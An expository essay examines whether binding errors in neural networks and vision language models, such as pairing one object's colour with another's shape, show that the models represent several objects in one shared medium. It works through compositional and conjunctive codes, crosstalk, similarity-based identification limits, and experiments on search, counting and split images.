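# Binding errors as evidence that a neural network represents objects in one shared medium

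## What feature binding is and what a shared medium would be

Feature binding is the representation of which features, such as colour, shape and place, belong to the same object. A network that processes a picture of a red square beside a green circle must represent which colour goes with which shape, as well as which colours and shapes are present. A binding error is a report that assigns a feature of one object to another, such as a report of a red circle in that scene. When the error occurs in perception, so that an observer sees an object that combines features of two objects in the scene, psychologists call it an illusory conjunction. People are prone to these when they must judge a display quickly or when their attention is on something else.

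Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this mistake. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, argue that it arises because several objects have to share one set of representational resources, and that a network with a dedicated code for every kind of object would not make it. O'Reilly and Busby, in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, describe the classical version of the problem as arising when "entirely separate units" process different pieces of information, such as colour and shape. The same mistake is therefore a sign of a shared medium on one account and of fragmentation on the other. The disagreement is partly about how networks work, but a good deal of it is about what is supposed to be shared, as a network of four units is enough to show.

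### Features, vectors and the four-unit example

A neural network holds information in the activity of its units. At any moment each unit's activity is a number, and the list of these numbers across a group of units is an activation vector. A feature is any property that the activity might carry. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, treat features as discrete items such as red, smooth or top-left, and define an object as a distinct subset of them. Location is included because two objects that match in everything else usually still differ in location. They describe a scene with two rows of ones and zeros. The feature code marks which features occur anywhere in the scene, and the object code marks which objects do. Anyone who has the object code can work out the feature code, but working out the object code from the feature code also requires binding information.

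A network can represent an item locally, with one unit used only for that item, or in a distributed way, with several active units that also help represent other items. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the example of four shapes in four colours, which makes sixteen items. A local code would use sixteen units, one per item. A distributed code could represent the same items with eight units, four for shape and four for colour, with two active for each item.

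Now shrink this to four units, standing for red, green, square and circle in that order. A red square alone produces (1,0,1,0) and a green circle alone produces (0,1,0,1). If both are in view and their activity adds, then

red square + green circle = (1,0,1,0) + (0,1,0,1) = (1,1,1,1)

green square + red circle = (0,1,1,0) + (1,0,0,1) = (1,1,1,1)

The two different scenes produce identical vectors. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2015) traces the example back to Frank Rosenblatt's work of 1961 and illustrates it with a square and a triangle at the top and bottom of a picture. The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg later named the problem the superposition catastrophe, a term that is still used.

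In this literature, superposition means holding several items at once as a sum of patterns over the same units. The sum (1,1,1,1) is ambiguous because it shows which features are present but not how they pair up. The readout, the later process that selects and uses information held in a representation, can therefore only guess the pairing, and with two equally likely scenes it will guess wrong half the time.

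Superposition can preserve which features belong together if the network combines each object's pattern with a separate tag vector, multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other, before adding the results. This is the idea behind tensor product representations. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) surveys them among several remedies. A later stage retrieves an object by multiplying the sum by that object's tag. If the tags, each of length one, are at right angles, this recovers the object exactly. If they overlap by 0.2, using the red square's tag gives the red square plus a fifth of the green circle, or (1, 0.2, 1, 0.2). This contamination from other items in the superposition is called crosstalk. The representation still contains the pairing, but errors become more frequent as the tags overlap more or the number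 of objects grows.

Interpretability researchers use the word superposition differently. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) it means that a layer with n dimensions represents many more than n features. A layer can do this while holding only one object at a time, and *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that a network that never needs more than one item at once can tolerate an extreme degree of it. The two phenomena may still be connected. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) hypothesizes that a neuron that fires for both "red" and "square" leads a model to pair features wrongly.

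### Compositional and conjunctive codes

The four-unit network uses a compositional code, which represents an object by combining feature codes that are reused for other objects. A conjunctive code has a dedicated representation for each combination. With units for red square, red circle, green square and green circle, the first scene becomes (1,0,0,1) and the second (0,1,1,0), so the two scenes no longer have the same code. In the terms of Huang and colleagues, if the two scenes are equally likely, the four conjunctive units carry one bit about the object code beyond what the feature code gives, and the four feature units carry none.

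A conjunctive code needs more units than a compositional one because it has a separate unit for each combination of features. Ten colours and ten shapes take 100 conjunctive units but only 20 feature units, and adding ten sizes raises those numbers to 1,000 and 30. A compositional code can represent a new shape in every colour by adding one unit. A conjunctive code also makes learning harder, because the units for a red square and a red circle have nothing in common, so what the network learns about red squares does not carry over to red circles.

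In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and Cohen say that a compositional system needs both reusable parts and a way to recombine them to fit the case at hand. They model this with two sets of parameters. Slow parameters fix the codes for colour or place over a long history, and fast parameters record which features currently go together. By that standard, the four-unit network is only half a compositional system, because it has the reusable parts but no fast parameters.

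Many codes lie between a purely compositional code and one with a unit for every combination. O'Reilly and Busby take three colours and three shapes, give each its own unit, and add a seventh unit that turns on for a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. That unit stays off for a red square with a green circle and turns on for a red circle with a green square. It also resolves every other confusion between displays of two objects that differ in both colour and shape. Its three combinations had to be chosen carefully, but their trained network learned workable mixtures by itself. With 200 hidden units, the network answered questions about two objects on a four-by-four grid, which allowed 62,400 possible inputs. After training on about a quarter of these, it got roughly 95% right on familiar objects in combinations of object and place that it had not seen. So a network can bind well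 with far fewer units than combinations, and a mostly compositional code may hold more pairing information than the bare example suggests.

### Three senses of "one shared medium"

A shared medium is a set of units or codes that a network uses to represent several objects at the same time. This definition is compatible with at least three claims, which are easy to confuse.

One is simultaneous use: the same units hold several objects at the same moment, as in the sum (1,1,1,1).

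Another is reuse, in which the network applies the same feature codes to every object, though perhaps in different places. A convolutional network does this by copying each of its feature detectors across the whole image. "Red" has the same code on the left as on the right, but a square on the left and a circle on the right activate different copies of the detectors. Greff and colleagues noted in 2015 that such objects do not interact if they are far enough apart. The slot-based networks in the 2020 survey go further by giving each object its own compartment and using the same format in every compartment.

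The third claim is that a single store holds all of an object's features, such as its colour and shape. Cognitive psychologists have a similar concept, the object file. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, describe it as a representation that retains an object's properties even while the object is out of sight, as when a golden ball rolls behind a box.

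Simultaneous use and reuse are about sharing across objects. The common store is about sharing across features. The phrase "separate stores" has a matching double meaning, since it can refer to distinct sets of units for each kind of feature or for each object. The claims come apart in almost every combination:

| Arrangement | Same units hold several objects at once | Feature codes reused across objects | An object's features in one store |
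|---|---|---|---|
| Four feature units | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sum of tagged object patterns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One slot per object, in a common format | No | Yes | Yes |
| A colour map and a shape map, each laid out by place | No | Yes | No |
| One unit per combination | No | No | Yes |

The top row explains much of the opening puzzle. In the four-unit network, both objects use the same units at once, as Campbell and colleagues stress, while colour and shape occupy different units, which is the emphasis of the classical account. Both descriptions fit the same diagram. We could also draw a box around all four units and call that a single store, so talk of separate stores is meaningful only where the groups of units can do something independently, for instance where one can fail or degrade without the other.

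Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. In a compositional code, a red square and a red circle share half their active units, whereas in a conjunctive code they share none, so the similarities between a network's vectors show which code it is closer to. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that takes images and text. The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and at 0.63 with the conjunctive one. This is good evidence of reuse, but each picture contained only one object, so it doesn't show whether two objects would occupy the same units at the same time.

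### How a vision language model holds an image

A vision language model takes in pictures and answers in text. It cuts the image into small patches, and an encoder turns each patch into an activation vector. The language model receives these vectors in a row with the vectors for the words of the question. Each place in the row is a token position, and each position has its own vector at every layer. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a weighted sum of transformed vectors from the positions available to it.

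At the start, a square on the left and a circle on the right are represented at different positions in the same codes, so the codes are reused but not used simultaneously. Attention can then combine the two objects at one position. Suppose the position that produces the answer weights them equally and, for simplicity, that their vectors are those of the four-unit example. It receives (½,½,½,½) whichever object had which colour, so the pairing is lost. With weights of 0.9 on the square and 0.1 on the circle, it receives (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) from the original scene and (0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1) from the swapped one, so the pairing is preserved. Whether such a model has a shared medium in the sense of simultaneous use may therefore depend on the layer, the position and how strongly attention favours one object.

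Measurements on the encoders fit this picture. Huang and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict the object code from a network's activity. In multi-object scenes, the probes recovered less than half of the binding information from the encoder's single summary vector for the whole image, but nearly all of it from the full set of spatial positions. These results are lower bounds, since a better probe might extract more, and they do not show that the model uses this information. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that vision-language models bind objects to places through two signals about their order, a primary one from the encoder and a secondary one that the language model forms itself.

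Current models still make binding errors. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked seven models about photographs with three to six objects of one kind, such as a row of cars. They counted a wrong answer as a misbinding if it matched another object in the row, and put answers that matched nothing in the row in a separate category. Misbindings made up 5.79% of all answers for Gemini-3.5-Flash, 9.31% for Qwen3-VL-Plus and 19.84% on average for five open models. Because this definition depends only on the answer, it would also count a model that failed to make out the target and picked some other colour in view. Xu and colleagues argue that the models were not guessing in this way, because about four in five misbindings matched an immediate neighbour of the target. In rows this short, however, a random pick among the other objects would land on a neighbour roughly six times in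 ten, so the excess over chance is only about 20 percentage points.

### Three kinds of unity

Claims about a shared medium are easily mistaken for claims about a unified mind, and "unified" has several meanings. Contents have representational unity when they are all part of one representation, or one system of representation. They have access unity when they are jointly available for reasoning, report and action. Experiences have phenomenal unity when a subject has them as parts of one overall experience.

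The four-unit vector has a minimal form of the first of these, since it holds red, green, square and circle together. A readout that could report all four would give it some access unity too, but it would still fail at binding. A network with one slot per object could bind without error while keeping its objects in separate compartments. Neither example settles any question about experience. This is easy to miss because "the binding problem" is also a name for the question of how a unitary experience arises from processing spread across the brain, as Greff and colleagues mention in their 2020 survey. *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* summarises Jerome Feldman's review of neural binding, which lists the subjective unity of perception and the binding of visual features as different problems. *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding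 Problem* makes a similar distinction and treats the binding of visual features as a functional problem.

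## The argument from interference to a shared medium

People who test a network usually treat a binding error as a plain failure. Campbell and colleagues treat it as a clue to how the network codes objects, and they call the implication surprising. Their inference covers only part of the distance from errors to a shared medium. The whole argument, in its strongest form, would run like this:

1. The network makes binding errors.
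2. These errors come from interference between the network's representations of the objects.
3. A network with a dedicated code for every combination of features would have no such interference.
4. So the network has compositional codes.
5. Compositional codes interfere only when the network uses them for several objects at the same time.
6. So the same units or codes hold several objects simultaneously, which makes them a shared medium in one sense of the term.
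7. A medium that holds several objects simultaneously also holds all their features in a single store.
8. So the network represents the scene in one medium, and its representation of the scene is unified.

Campbell and colleagues assert the first three steps and conclude the fourth. They come close to the fifth, because in the theory they draw on, interference comes from using compositional codes for several objects at once. But they use this sharing as part of their explanation of the errors and don't set out to establish it. Steps 7 and 8 extend their argument, as Campbell and colleagues conclude nothing about a single store, let alone a unified mind.

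The inference to step 4 matters because most of the models they tested were proprietary, so they had to rely on the errors as evidence instead of inspecting the activity inside. Their experiments link the errors to how features overlap in a scene. If dedicated codes could not produce this pattern, the codes are not all dedicated. Concluding that they are compositional would also require that a network have only one kind of code or the other, and the mixed codes in O'Reilly and Busby's network are a counterexample. The safer conclusion is that the codes are at least partly compositional.

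The absence of binding errors does not show that a network lacks compositional codes. A network can have such codes and still avoid binding errors, for instance by giving each object its own slot or attending to objects one by one. Campbell and colleagues recommend both remedies because they prevent errors while keeping the codes compositional. They are more pessimistic about training a model on scenes with many objects. They argue that, to the extent such training removed the errors, it would do so by replacing compositional codes with dedicated ones, and the model would generalize less well. O'Reilly and Busby's network bound features well in combinations it had not seen in training, which suggests that the loss of generalization need not be large in a small task.

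### The curse of generalization

The theory behind steps 2 and 3 comes from *No Coincidence, George*, a paper that Frankland, Webb, Cohen and later Lewis have rewritten several times. The title refers to the psychologist George Miller, who noticed in 1956 that people run into similar limits in quite different tasks, such as remembering digits and matching a tone to one of several reference tones. He couldn't convince himself that this was only a coincidence. In an early version of the paper, Frankland and colleagues attributed these limits to compositional codes and spoke of a "curse of compositionality". In the latest version, they speak of a "curse of generalization" and describe a tradeoff in which the better a set of representations carries over to new situations, the fewer distinct items a system can process in parallel.

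The change of name reflects a second source of interference, semantic codes. These represent similar features by similar patterns, so someone who knows red berries are poisonous will also be wary of orange ones. Like compositional codes, they help with new cases but make representations overlap. In a full draft of the paper, Frankland and colleagues measure the overlap by counting the bits in which two codes differ. The fewer bits differ, the less noise it takes to turn one code into the other.

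Suppose that every object has a code of 1,000 bits, half for colour and half for shape. A red square and a red circle share the colour half, so they can differ in at most 500 bits. Semantic structure can put codes much closer together. If about a thousand shades are spaced evenly along a single line from one extreme to the other, each shade differs from its neighbour by only one bit.

Frankland and colleagues compare these distances with a theoretical upper limit, the Singleton bound, under which a thousand unstructured codes of this length could differ from one another in about 991 bits. Binary codes cannot reach that limit. At any given bit, no more than about half of the pairs in a large set can differ, so the closest pair cannot be much more than 500 bits apart. For the same reason, the limit for the colour half and the shape half separately is about 250 bits each. Splitting the code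 in two still halves the distance, so the argument holds, but the unstructured codes are less well separated than the draft suggests.

The draft also contains a small model that is more informative for this argument. Its items vary on two dimensions with 256 values each, giving 65,536 possible combinations. Each item's two values stay joined, which is a simple form of binding, and the similarity between values falls exponentially with the distance between them. Frankland and colleagues gave the model two tests. In the similarity test, it had to pick which of two items was closer to a probe on one dimension, and a moderate spread of similarity worked best. In the identification test, it received one feature of an item and had to report the other. Any increase in the spread worsened performance on this test, and the harm grew with the number of items.

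The model had the pairings from the start, so missing binding information cannot have caused its errors. They occurred because the items had similar feature values. "Interference" in step 2 therefore covers at least two kinds of failure, since the pairing can be missing or can be present but hard to recover.

Frankland and colleagues assume that all the items in a scene use the same set of codes, and derive from this a limit on how many items the system can keep apart. Inferring shared codes from an observed limit reverses this reasoning, going from an effect to one of its possible causes. The inference is good only to the extent that other causes are unlikely.

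Henderson and McClelland (2011) gave an earlier network account of the same difficulty in *A PDP model of the simultaneous perception of multiple objects*. They start from the need to recognise a word anywhere in the visual field without relearning it for each position. A network can do this by discarding the word's position and keeping only its letters and their order. But if it processes FORK and POLE together, the same letters also support FOLK and PORK.

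They built a network for 64 artificial objects that could appear along a row of 24 positions. One part of it, modelled on the brain's ventral visual pathway, had to identify an object wherever it appeared. Smaller hidden layers forced this part to compress its input, which tended to improve its recognition of objects at new positions but worsen its recognition of two objects at once. Across 455 simulations with various layer sizes, the correlation between the two abilities was −0.386. This accounts for only about 15% of the variation, so the tradeoff had many exceptions.

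A second part of the network, modelled on the dorsal pathway, had to produce an action suited to each object at its position. It worked for objects it had not been trained on, and it made almost no errors with two objects at once. The same object at two different positions produced nearly unrelated activity in the hidden layer, with an average correlation of 0.064, so two objects in different places could interfere very little. This part avoided interference by learning to generalize across objects separately at each position, which required a hidden layer of around 144 units. When Henderson and McClelland connected the two parts, the network named both objects correctly on 96.5% of trials, against 26.8% for the ventral part alone. Generalization limits parallel processing when objects have to use the same patterns, and a network with enough units can sometimes avoid this overlap.

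### How fast identification falls with the number of items

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026), in *Bound by Semanticity*, turn the tradeoff into theorems. They imagine a model that holds n items and receives a probe. Each item x has a similarity g(x, p) to the probe p, and the model chooses item i with probability

P(choose i) = g(xᵢ, p) / [g(x₁, p) + … + g(xₙ, p)]

In the identification task, the probe is one of the items, and the model has to pick it out. In the generalization task, the probe is a new stimulus, and the model has to pick the item closest to it. To get exact results, Nurisso and colleagues use a simplified similarity that is 1 within a certain distance of the probe and 0 beyond it. If no item falls within range, the model guesses. Let b be the share of all stimuli within range of a given stimulus, and suppose b is the same for every stimulus.

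With two items the formulas follow in a couple of lines. In identification the probed item is always within range. The other one is within range with probability b, and then the model has to toss a coin, so

identification = (1 − b) + b/2 = 1 − b/2

In generalization the model answers correctly for certain if exactly one item is within range, which happens with probability 2b(1 − b). Otherwise it tosses a coin. This gives

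generalization = ½ + b − b²

A narrow range makes identification nearly perfect but leaves generalization at chance. Generalization peaks at b = 0.5, where both probabilities are 0.75. Both decline as b rises further, because too many items look alike. If b varies across the space, the generalization score falls by the variance of b, so a crowded and uneven space is harder to generalize over than a uniform one.

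For n items the results are

identification = [1 − (1 − b)ⁿ] / (nb)

generalization = 1/n + the sum, for k from 1 to n − 1, of [(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ − (1 − b)ⁿ] / k

At b = 0.5, the best value for generalizing with two items, identification drops from 0.75 with two items to 0.47 with four and 0.25 with eight. The table compares these figures with those for a much narrower range.

| Items | Identification, b = 0.5 | Generalization, b = 0.5 | Identification, b = 0.1 | Generalization, b = 0.1 | Guessing |
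|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.125 |

When n is large, identification accuracy is close to 1/(nb), because the model rules out the items that are out of range and picks at random among the remaining nb or so. Nurisso and colleagues call this a sharp collapse, though chance accuracy also declines as 1/n. At b = 0.5, the model can rule out half the items, so it does about twice as well as chance at any large n.

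In the last row, with eight items, the narrow range is better at both tasks, which complicates the idea that the curse is inescapable. Nurisso and colleagues note that a model facing many items does better with a low resolution, though it then makes more errors when there are few items. The steep decline therefore occurs when a system tuned for small sets is given large ones. Training on crowded scenes might lead a network to narrow its range of similarities, but how far large models do this is an open question.

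The theorems assume a common similarity space, but they do not imply a common store. The choice rule needs a similarity between the probe and each item, so the probe and items must have a common format in which they can be compared. The rule never adds the items together. If each of the eight items were stored in a separate compartment, and a later process compared the probe with every compartment and chose by the same rule, all the numbers in the table would stay the same. The items compete in the denominator of the rule, which describes the choice, so the storage can be divided to any degree.

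This already weakens step 5, the claim that codes interfere only if they hold several objects at once. In the compartment version, the objects share only a format, yet the model still confuses them more often as their number grows.

### Crosstalk and ambiguity

A superposition can keep its pairings and still produce errors, and for a simple scheme the error rate takes only a few lines to derive. Take K objects, each with a colour and a shape, and let every colour and every shape be a random vector with d entries, each +1 or −1. Bind a colour c to its shape s by multiplying them entry by entry. The result has d entries, whereas the tensor products of the previous section would need d². Then add the K products together:

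M = c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + c_K s_K

To retrieve the shape of the first object, multiply M by its colour c₁, again entry by entry. Each entry of c₁ times itself is 1, so

c₁M = s₁ + c₁c₂s₂ + … + c₁c_K s_K

The first term is the right shape and the rest is crosstalk. Now score this result against s₁ by multiplying matching entries and adding up. The first term contributes exactly d. Each of the other K − 1 terms contributes d numbers that are +1 or −1 at random. These average out at zero, with a variance of (K − 1)d, so the noise is typically about √((K − 1)d). Hence

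signal / noise = d / √((K − 1)d) = √(d / (K − 1))

For d = 100 and K = 5 the signal is 100, the noise is 20 and the ratio is 5.

A binding error occurs when the shape of another object scores higher than s₁. A wrong shape scores zero on average, with a spread of √(Kd), or about 22 in this example. The combined noise in the two scores has a spread of 30, and an error occurs only when that noise exceeds s₁'s average lead of 100. For any particular wrong shape, this happens about once in 2,300 attempts. With only 25 dimensions it happens about once in 20 attempts, and with 400 it practically never happens.

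Similar codes make confusions more likely, as expected from the curse of generalization. If the colours of the first two objects agree in 60 of their 100 entries instead of the usual 50 or so, the second object's shape gets an average score of 20, and a confusion between the two becomes several times more likely. This happened in the model with 65,536 items, where the pairings were intact and similarity alone caused the errors. More dimensions still help, because the correct shape's lead grows in proportion to d, while the noise grows only in proportion to the square root of d.

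Now leave out the multiplication and simply add all the colours and shapes:

c₁ + s₁ + c₂ + s₂ + … + c_K + s_K

The sum stays the same if any two objects swap shapes, and increasing the number of dimensions, d, doesn't remove this ambiguity. With a million dimensions, a readout could identify every colour and every shape with near certainty but could only pair them by chance. If the K colours and K shapes are all different, it would give a particular object the right shape with probability 1/K.

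The two failures behave differently in other ways as well. Crosstalk lessens if the network has more units or less noise, while ambiguity depends only on which features are present. It vanishes when all the objects have the same colour, since there is then nothing to exchange. Crosstalk between two red objects gets worse, because the colour no longer singles out one shape, and a readout that asks for "the shape of the red one" gets both. (A second tag, such as location, would separate them again.)

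Crosstalk and ambiguity also differ in what they imply about storage. In the sum M, each object's colour and shape are merged into a product, and the products for all the objects are superimposed on the same d units. If a network's errors come from this kind of crosstalk, it has a shared medium in a strong sense. Ambiguity implies much less, because a network with separate stores for colours and shapes would lose the pairing just as completely. Crosstalk would therefore support the full argument better, but the textbook example of a binding error, the vector (1,1,1,1), is a case of ambiguity.

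### Can a network confuse dedicated codes?

Campbell and colleagues' inference depends mostly on step 3, which is too strong as a general claim. Dedicated codes prevent interference if they are perfectly distinct and there is no noise, but a real network may meet neither condition.

Noise alone is the lesser concern because we can calculate how often it would produce binding errors. A network might have sixteen units, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes, and be shown a red square and a green circle. If noise sometimes makes a wrong unit win, it is as likely to pick a blue triangle as a red circle. Only two of the fourteen absent combinations, the red circle and the green square, recombine features in the scene, so they should make up about 14% of these errors. A share well above that needs another explanation.

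Overlap is a more serious difficulty, since a code can be dedicated to one combination and still resemble the codes for others. For example, Nurisso and colleagues trained a toy network only to reproduce its inputs, with 50 inputs to represent in 10 dimensions. The network spread the 50 codes as far apart as it could, but 50 directions cannot all be at right angles in 10 dimensions, so some interference remained. They describe their whole theory as a theory of non-compositional representations and leave the compositional case to future work. So the formulas that are supposed to explain why networks struggle with several objects do not require compositional codes.

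Henderson and McClelland's network made binding errors even though each of its 64 objects had its own output unit, a fully dedicated code. When they cut the processing time short, about 17% of its responses were objects that combined features of the two in view. None combined a feature in view with one from a matched object that was absent, as some would have if the network had been guessing. A defender of step 3 can reply that the features were mixed earlier, in hidden layers whose units served many objects. That may well be so, but then dedicated codes at one stage do not protect a network from overlap at another, and we cannot tell from an error at which stage the codes overlapped.

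The best reply to the objection is about the pattern of errors. If dedicated codes overlap only because some objects resemble others, errors should follow overall similarity. A network shown a red square and a blue circle should then report an orange square in place of the red one as readily as it reports a red circle, provided that both errors are equally similar to what it was shown. Compositional codes without binding make the red circle more likely, because red and a circle are both present, whereas orange is not. More recombination errors than similarity would produce would therefore count in favour of compositional codes.

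A red circle resembles two objects in the scene, the red square in colour and the green circle in shape, while an orange square closely resembles only the red square. A fair version of this test has to correct for this difference. Suppose the code for a red circle has an overlap of 0.4 with the code for each of the two objects. Its total support is then 0.8, so a matched orange square would need an overlap of 0.8 with the red square alone. Without this adjustment, overlapping dedicated codes would also produce an excess of recombinations, and the test would misclassify them as compositional.

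How closely can dedicated codes imitate compositional ones? Give each of the four combinations of red or green with square or circle a vector of length one. Let two vectors have an overlap of q if the objects share one feature and no overlap if they share none. Add the vectors for a red square and a green circle, and separately those for a red circle and a green square. The squared distance between the two sums is

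4 − 8q

With no overlap (q = 0), the squared distance between the two scenes is 4 and they are easy to tell apart. At q = 0.4 it is 0.8, so the code still distinguishes the pairings, but much less noise is enough to hide the difference. At q = 0.5 the distance is zero and the scenes are identical. A red square and a red circle have this same overlap of 0.5 in the four-unit compositional code. Any two sets of vectors with the same lengths and overlaps are rotations of each other, so at q = 0.5 the supposedly dedicated code is a rotation of the compositional code.

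This preserves a good part of step 4. If a dedicated code imitates a compositional one perfectly, the two no longer differ, so the inference doesn't need to distinguish them. If the imitation is imperfect, they differ in degree, and the error rate alone is little evidence of how much, because a code with q = 0.4 and plenty of noise can be wrong as often as one with q = 0.48 and very little. Once guessing and general similarity are ruled out, frequent recombination errors support the claim that the network's codes overlap largely according to shared features. That is weaker than "the network has compositional codes", although for Qwen2.5-VL the similarities that Haputhanthri and colleagues measured inside the model point the same way.

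### From compositional codes to one store

Even if step 4 is granted in this form, the next two steps still need an argument, because a network can reuse a code for different objects without using it for them simultaneously. When a vision language model confuses two objects, the error may arise where attention combines their vectors at one position, which would be simultaneous use. It may also arise in a comparison like the one in Nurisso and colleagues' choice rule, where the objects are never stored together. Error rates that rise with the number of objects are compatible with both.

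Step 7 is false as a general principle. The four-unit network is a counterexample, because an engineer could put its colour units and shape units on separate machines without changing any of its errors.

The step can still hold for a particular network. It would hold for one that stored the sum M, because no group of its units holds only colours or only shapes, and damage to any of them would slightly degrade every object and every feature. Such a network should also get nearly all the pairings right when it has a few objects and enough units, and become less reliable with each further object, as √(d / (K − 1)) describes. A network that can name every feature in the scene but guesses at the pairings does not support the step, however many binding errors it makes.

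## Evidence from vision language models

Campbell and colleagues inferred compositional codes from binding errors in GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Newer models have replaced all four, so the error rates are out of date. But later researchers have reused the experimental designs on open models, whose internal activity they can also measure, and on some of the strong models of 2026.

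### Search, counting and description

In a visual search task, the observer decides whether a target is present among other objects, called distractors. Campbell and colleagues used 4 to 50 distractors and 1,000 images for each version of the task, with a target in half of the images. In one version, the target was a green circle among red circles, so colour alone was enough to identify it. In another, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so the models needed both colour and shape to identify it. A parallel set of images showed three-dimensional spheres and cubes.

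All four models were always correct when a single feature distinguished the target, however many distractors there were. When only a combination of features distinguished it, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell sharply as more objects were added.

A network could solve the harder version without binding anything, even though the contrast looks like trouble with binding. A display of two red Ls and two green Ts has two objects of each color and two of each letter. Adding a green L as the target makes three green objects and three Ls, but leaves two red objects and two Ts. A network that only added up features, like the one with four units, could therefore detect the target because there would be one more L than red objects. With 50 distractors, it would have to distinguish a count of 26 Ls from a count of 25 red objects, and a little noise would hide the difference. Accuracy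 that starts high and falls with the number of objects is therefore compatible with a code that contains no pairings of features.

In a later experiment, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, had three lightweight models (two versions of Gemini Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B) look for a yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares. Another condition also included blue circles, which happens to prevent a model from detecting the yellow square just by counting each colour and shape. A yellow square and a blue circle have the same features between them as a yellow circle and a blue square, so the totals can be the same whether or not a yellow square is present. The models made more errors with the blue circles included, and people did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models fail to group objects by their features, but relying on totals would have the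 same effect.

The counting experiment of Campbell and colleagues used 1 to 20 objects, which were either identical or each had their own colour, shape or both. Accuracy was very high up to about five objects and dropped sharply from six. It was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, and lowest when the objects were identical. Four image generators, including DALL-E 3, had a similar limit when asked to draw a given number of animals or food items.

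Campbell and colleagues attribute the effect of variety to interference, since objects that differ more share fewer codes. But identical objects have no differing features to swap, so the errors can't come from wrong pairings, and the difficulty must be in keeping the objects apart. It may even arise in the text the model writes. The instructions told the models to describe each object before giving the total, and it is easier to keep one's place in a list of different objects than in a list of twelve red circles.

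For the description task, Campbell and colleagues introduced the number of feature triplets in a scene as a measure of the risk of binding errors. A feature triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet because two are green and two are triangles. A model that combines these features incorrectly could report a yellow X. The scenes had 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 solid ones, and the models had to list the colour and shape of each. The score was the number of changes needed to turn the model's list into the correct one. Errors increased with the number of objects and were most frequent in the scenes with the most triplets.

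A model that had lost track of which colour went with which shape, and was guessing, should do better on the triplet in the example than on three objects that share no features. The triplet's colours and shapes can be paired in only two distinguishable ways, and random pairing gives the right scene two times in three. A red square, a green circle and a blue star can be paired in six ways, so random pairing is right only one time in six. But the models did worse where triplets were common, which suggests that they had pairing information and that similar objects made it harder to use.

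To get scenes with many triplets, Campbell and colleagues reduced the variety of colours and shapes, which also made the objects more alike in general. A model that skips one of several similar objects gets a worse score, just like a model that wrongly reports a yellow X. Counting the yellow Xs separately, and comparing them with equally similar objects that recombine nothing, would have been a stronger test.

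Together these experiments support the view that a model reuses the same medium to represent different objects, since errors that depend on shared features are hard to explain otherwise. But we can't tell from a model's answers alone where in the model the codes overlap, or whether any units hold several objects at once.

### One image or three

Campbell and colleagues also tried to reduce the interference by dividing a scene into several images. On each of 200 trials, the model received a source pair of shapes and two target pairs, and had to choose the target pair with the same relations as the source pair, such as "same shape, different colour". The three pairs appeared either together in one image (the unified condition) or in separate images given in sequence (the decomposed condition). The models also answered simpler questions about the same objects. The table gives the percentage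 of correct answers with one image and then with three.

| Model | Choosing the matching pair | Relation within a pair | Features of all six objects | One feature of one object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 91 → 99 | 80 → 91 | 85 → 100 | 95 → 98 |
| GPT-4o | 99 → 100 | 88 → 98 | 97 → 100 | 86 → 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100 → 100 | 92 → 99 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56 → 60 | 84 → 89 | 100 → 100 | 81 → 83 |

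Splitting the image never reduced accuracy, and it eliminated all of GPT-4v's errors in listing the features of all six objects. Gemini's gains were so small that the confidence intervals for the two conditions overlap.

Splitting the objects across three images changes little for the language model. In the usual design, it still receives the vectors for all three images in one sequence, processes them with the same weights and can attend to any of them. The objects share their codes as much as before and are all still in one context. If that were enough to cause interference, using three images would not have helped. So the medium in which the objects interfere, if there is one, must be narrower than the whole context.

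The interference between objects may occur in the image encoder, which typically processes each image separately. Its attention can mix a circle and a square in the same image, but if they are in different images, they cannot affect each other until both reach the language model. If the interference occurs there, splitting the objects across images reduces simultaneous use of the medium at an early stage while leaving its reuse intact, which would support a shared medium in the stronger sense. Campbell and colleagues could not check this in proprietary models.

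But splitting the image changes other things too. A pair with its own image may take up more patches, so the model receives it in finer detail. The pair is also easier to find, because the model can go by the order of the three images instead of having to locate "the pair on the bottom left" in a single one. Gemini's results suggest that finding objects was part of the problem. From the single image, Gemini listed the colours and shapes of all six objects in their right places without a mistake, but it was right only 81% of the time when asked for one feature of one object. GPT-4o had a similar gap, with 97% on the full list and 86% on the single feature. These models could extract the pairings from the image, so many of their errors on the narrower question must have come from the readout. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) offers a related explanation. It traces binding errors in scenes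 with little variety to degraded position codes, which a model uses to look objects up, and reports that intervening on these codes improved performance.

Xu and colleagues went further than splitting and cropped their photographs to the object being asked about, or to that object and its immediate surroundings. This helped some models and not others. If interference between neighbouring objects in the encoder were the main cause of the errors, cropping should have helped more of them. But the questions also had to be reworded to fit the cropped images, so this test, too, changes more than one thing at a time.

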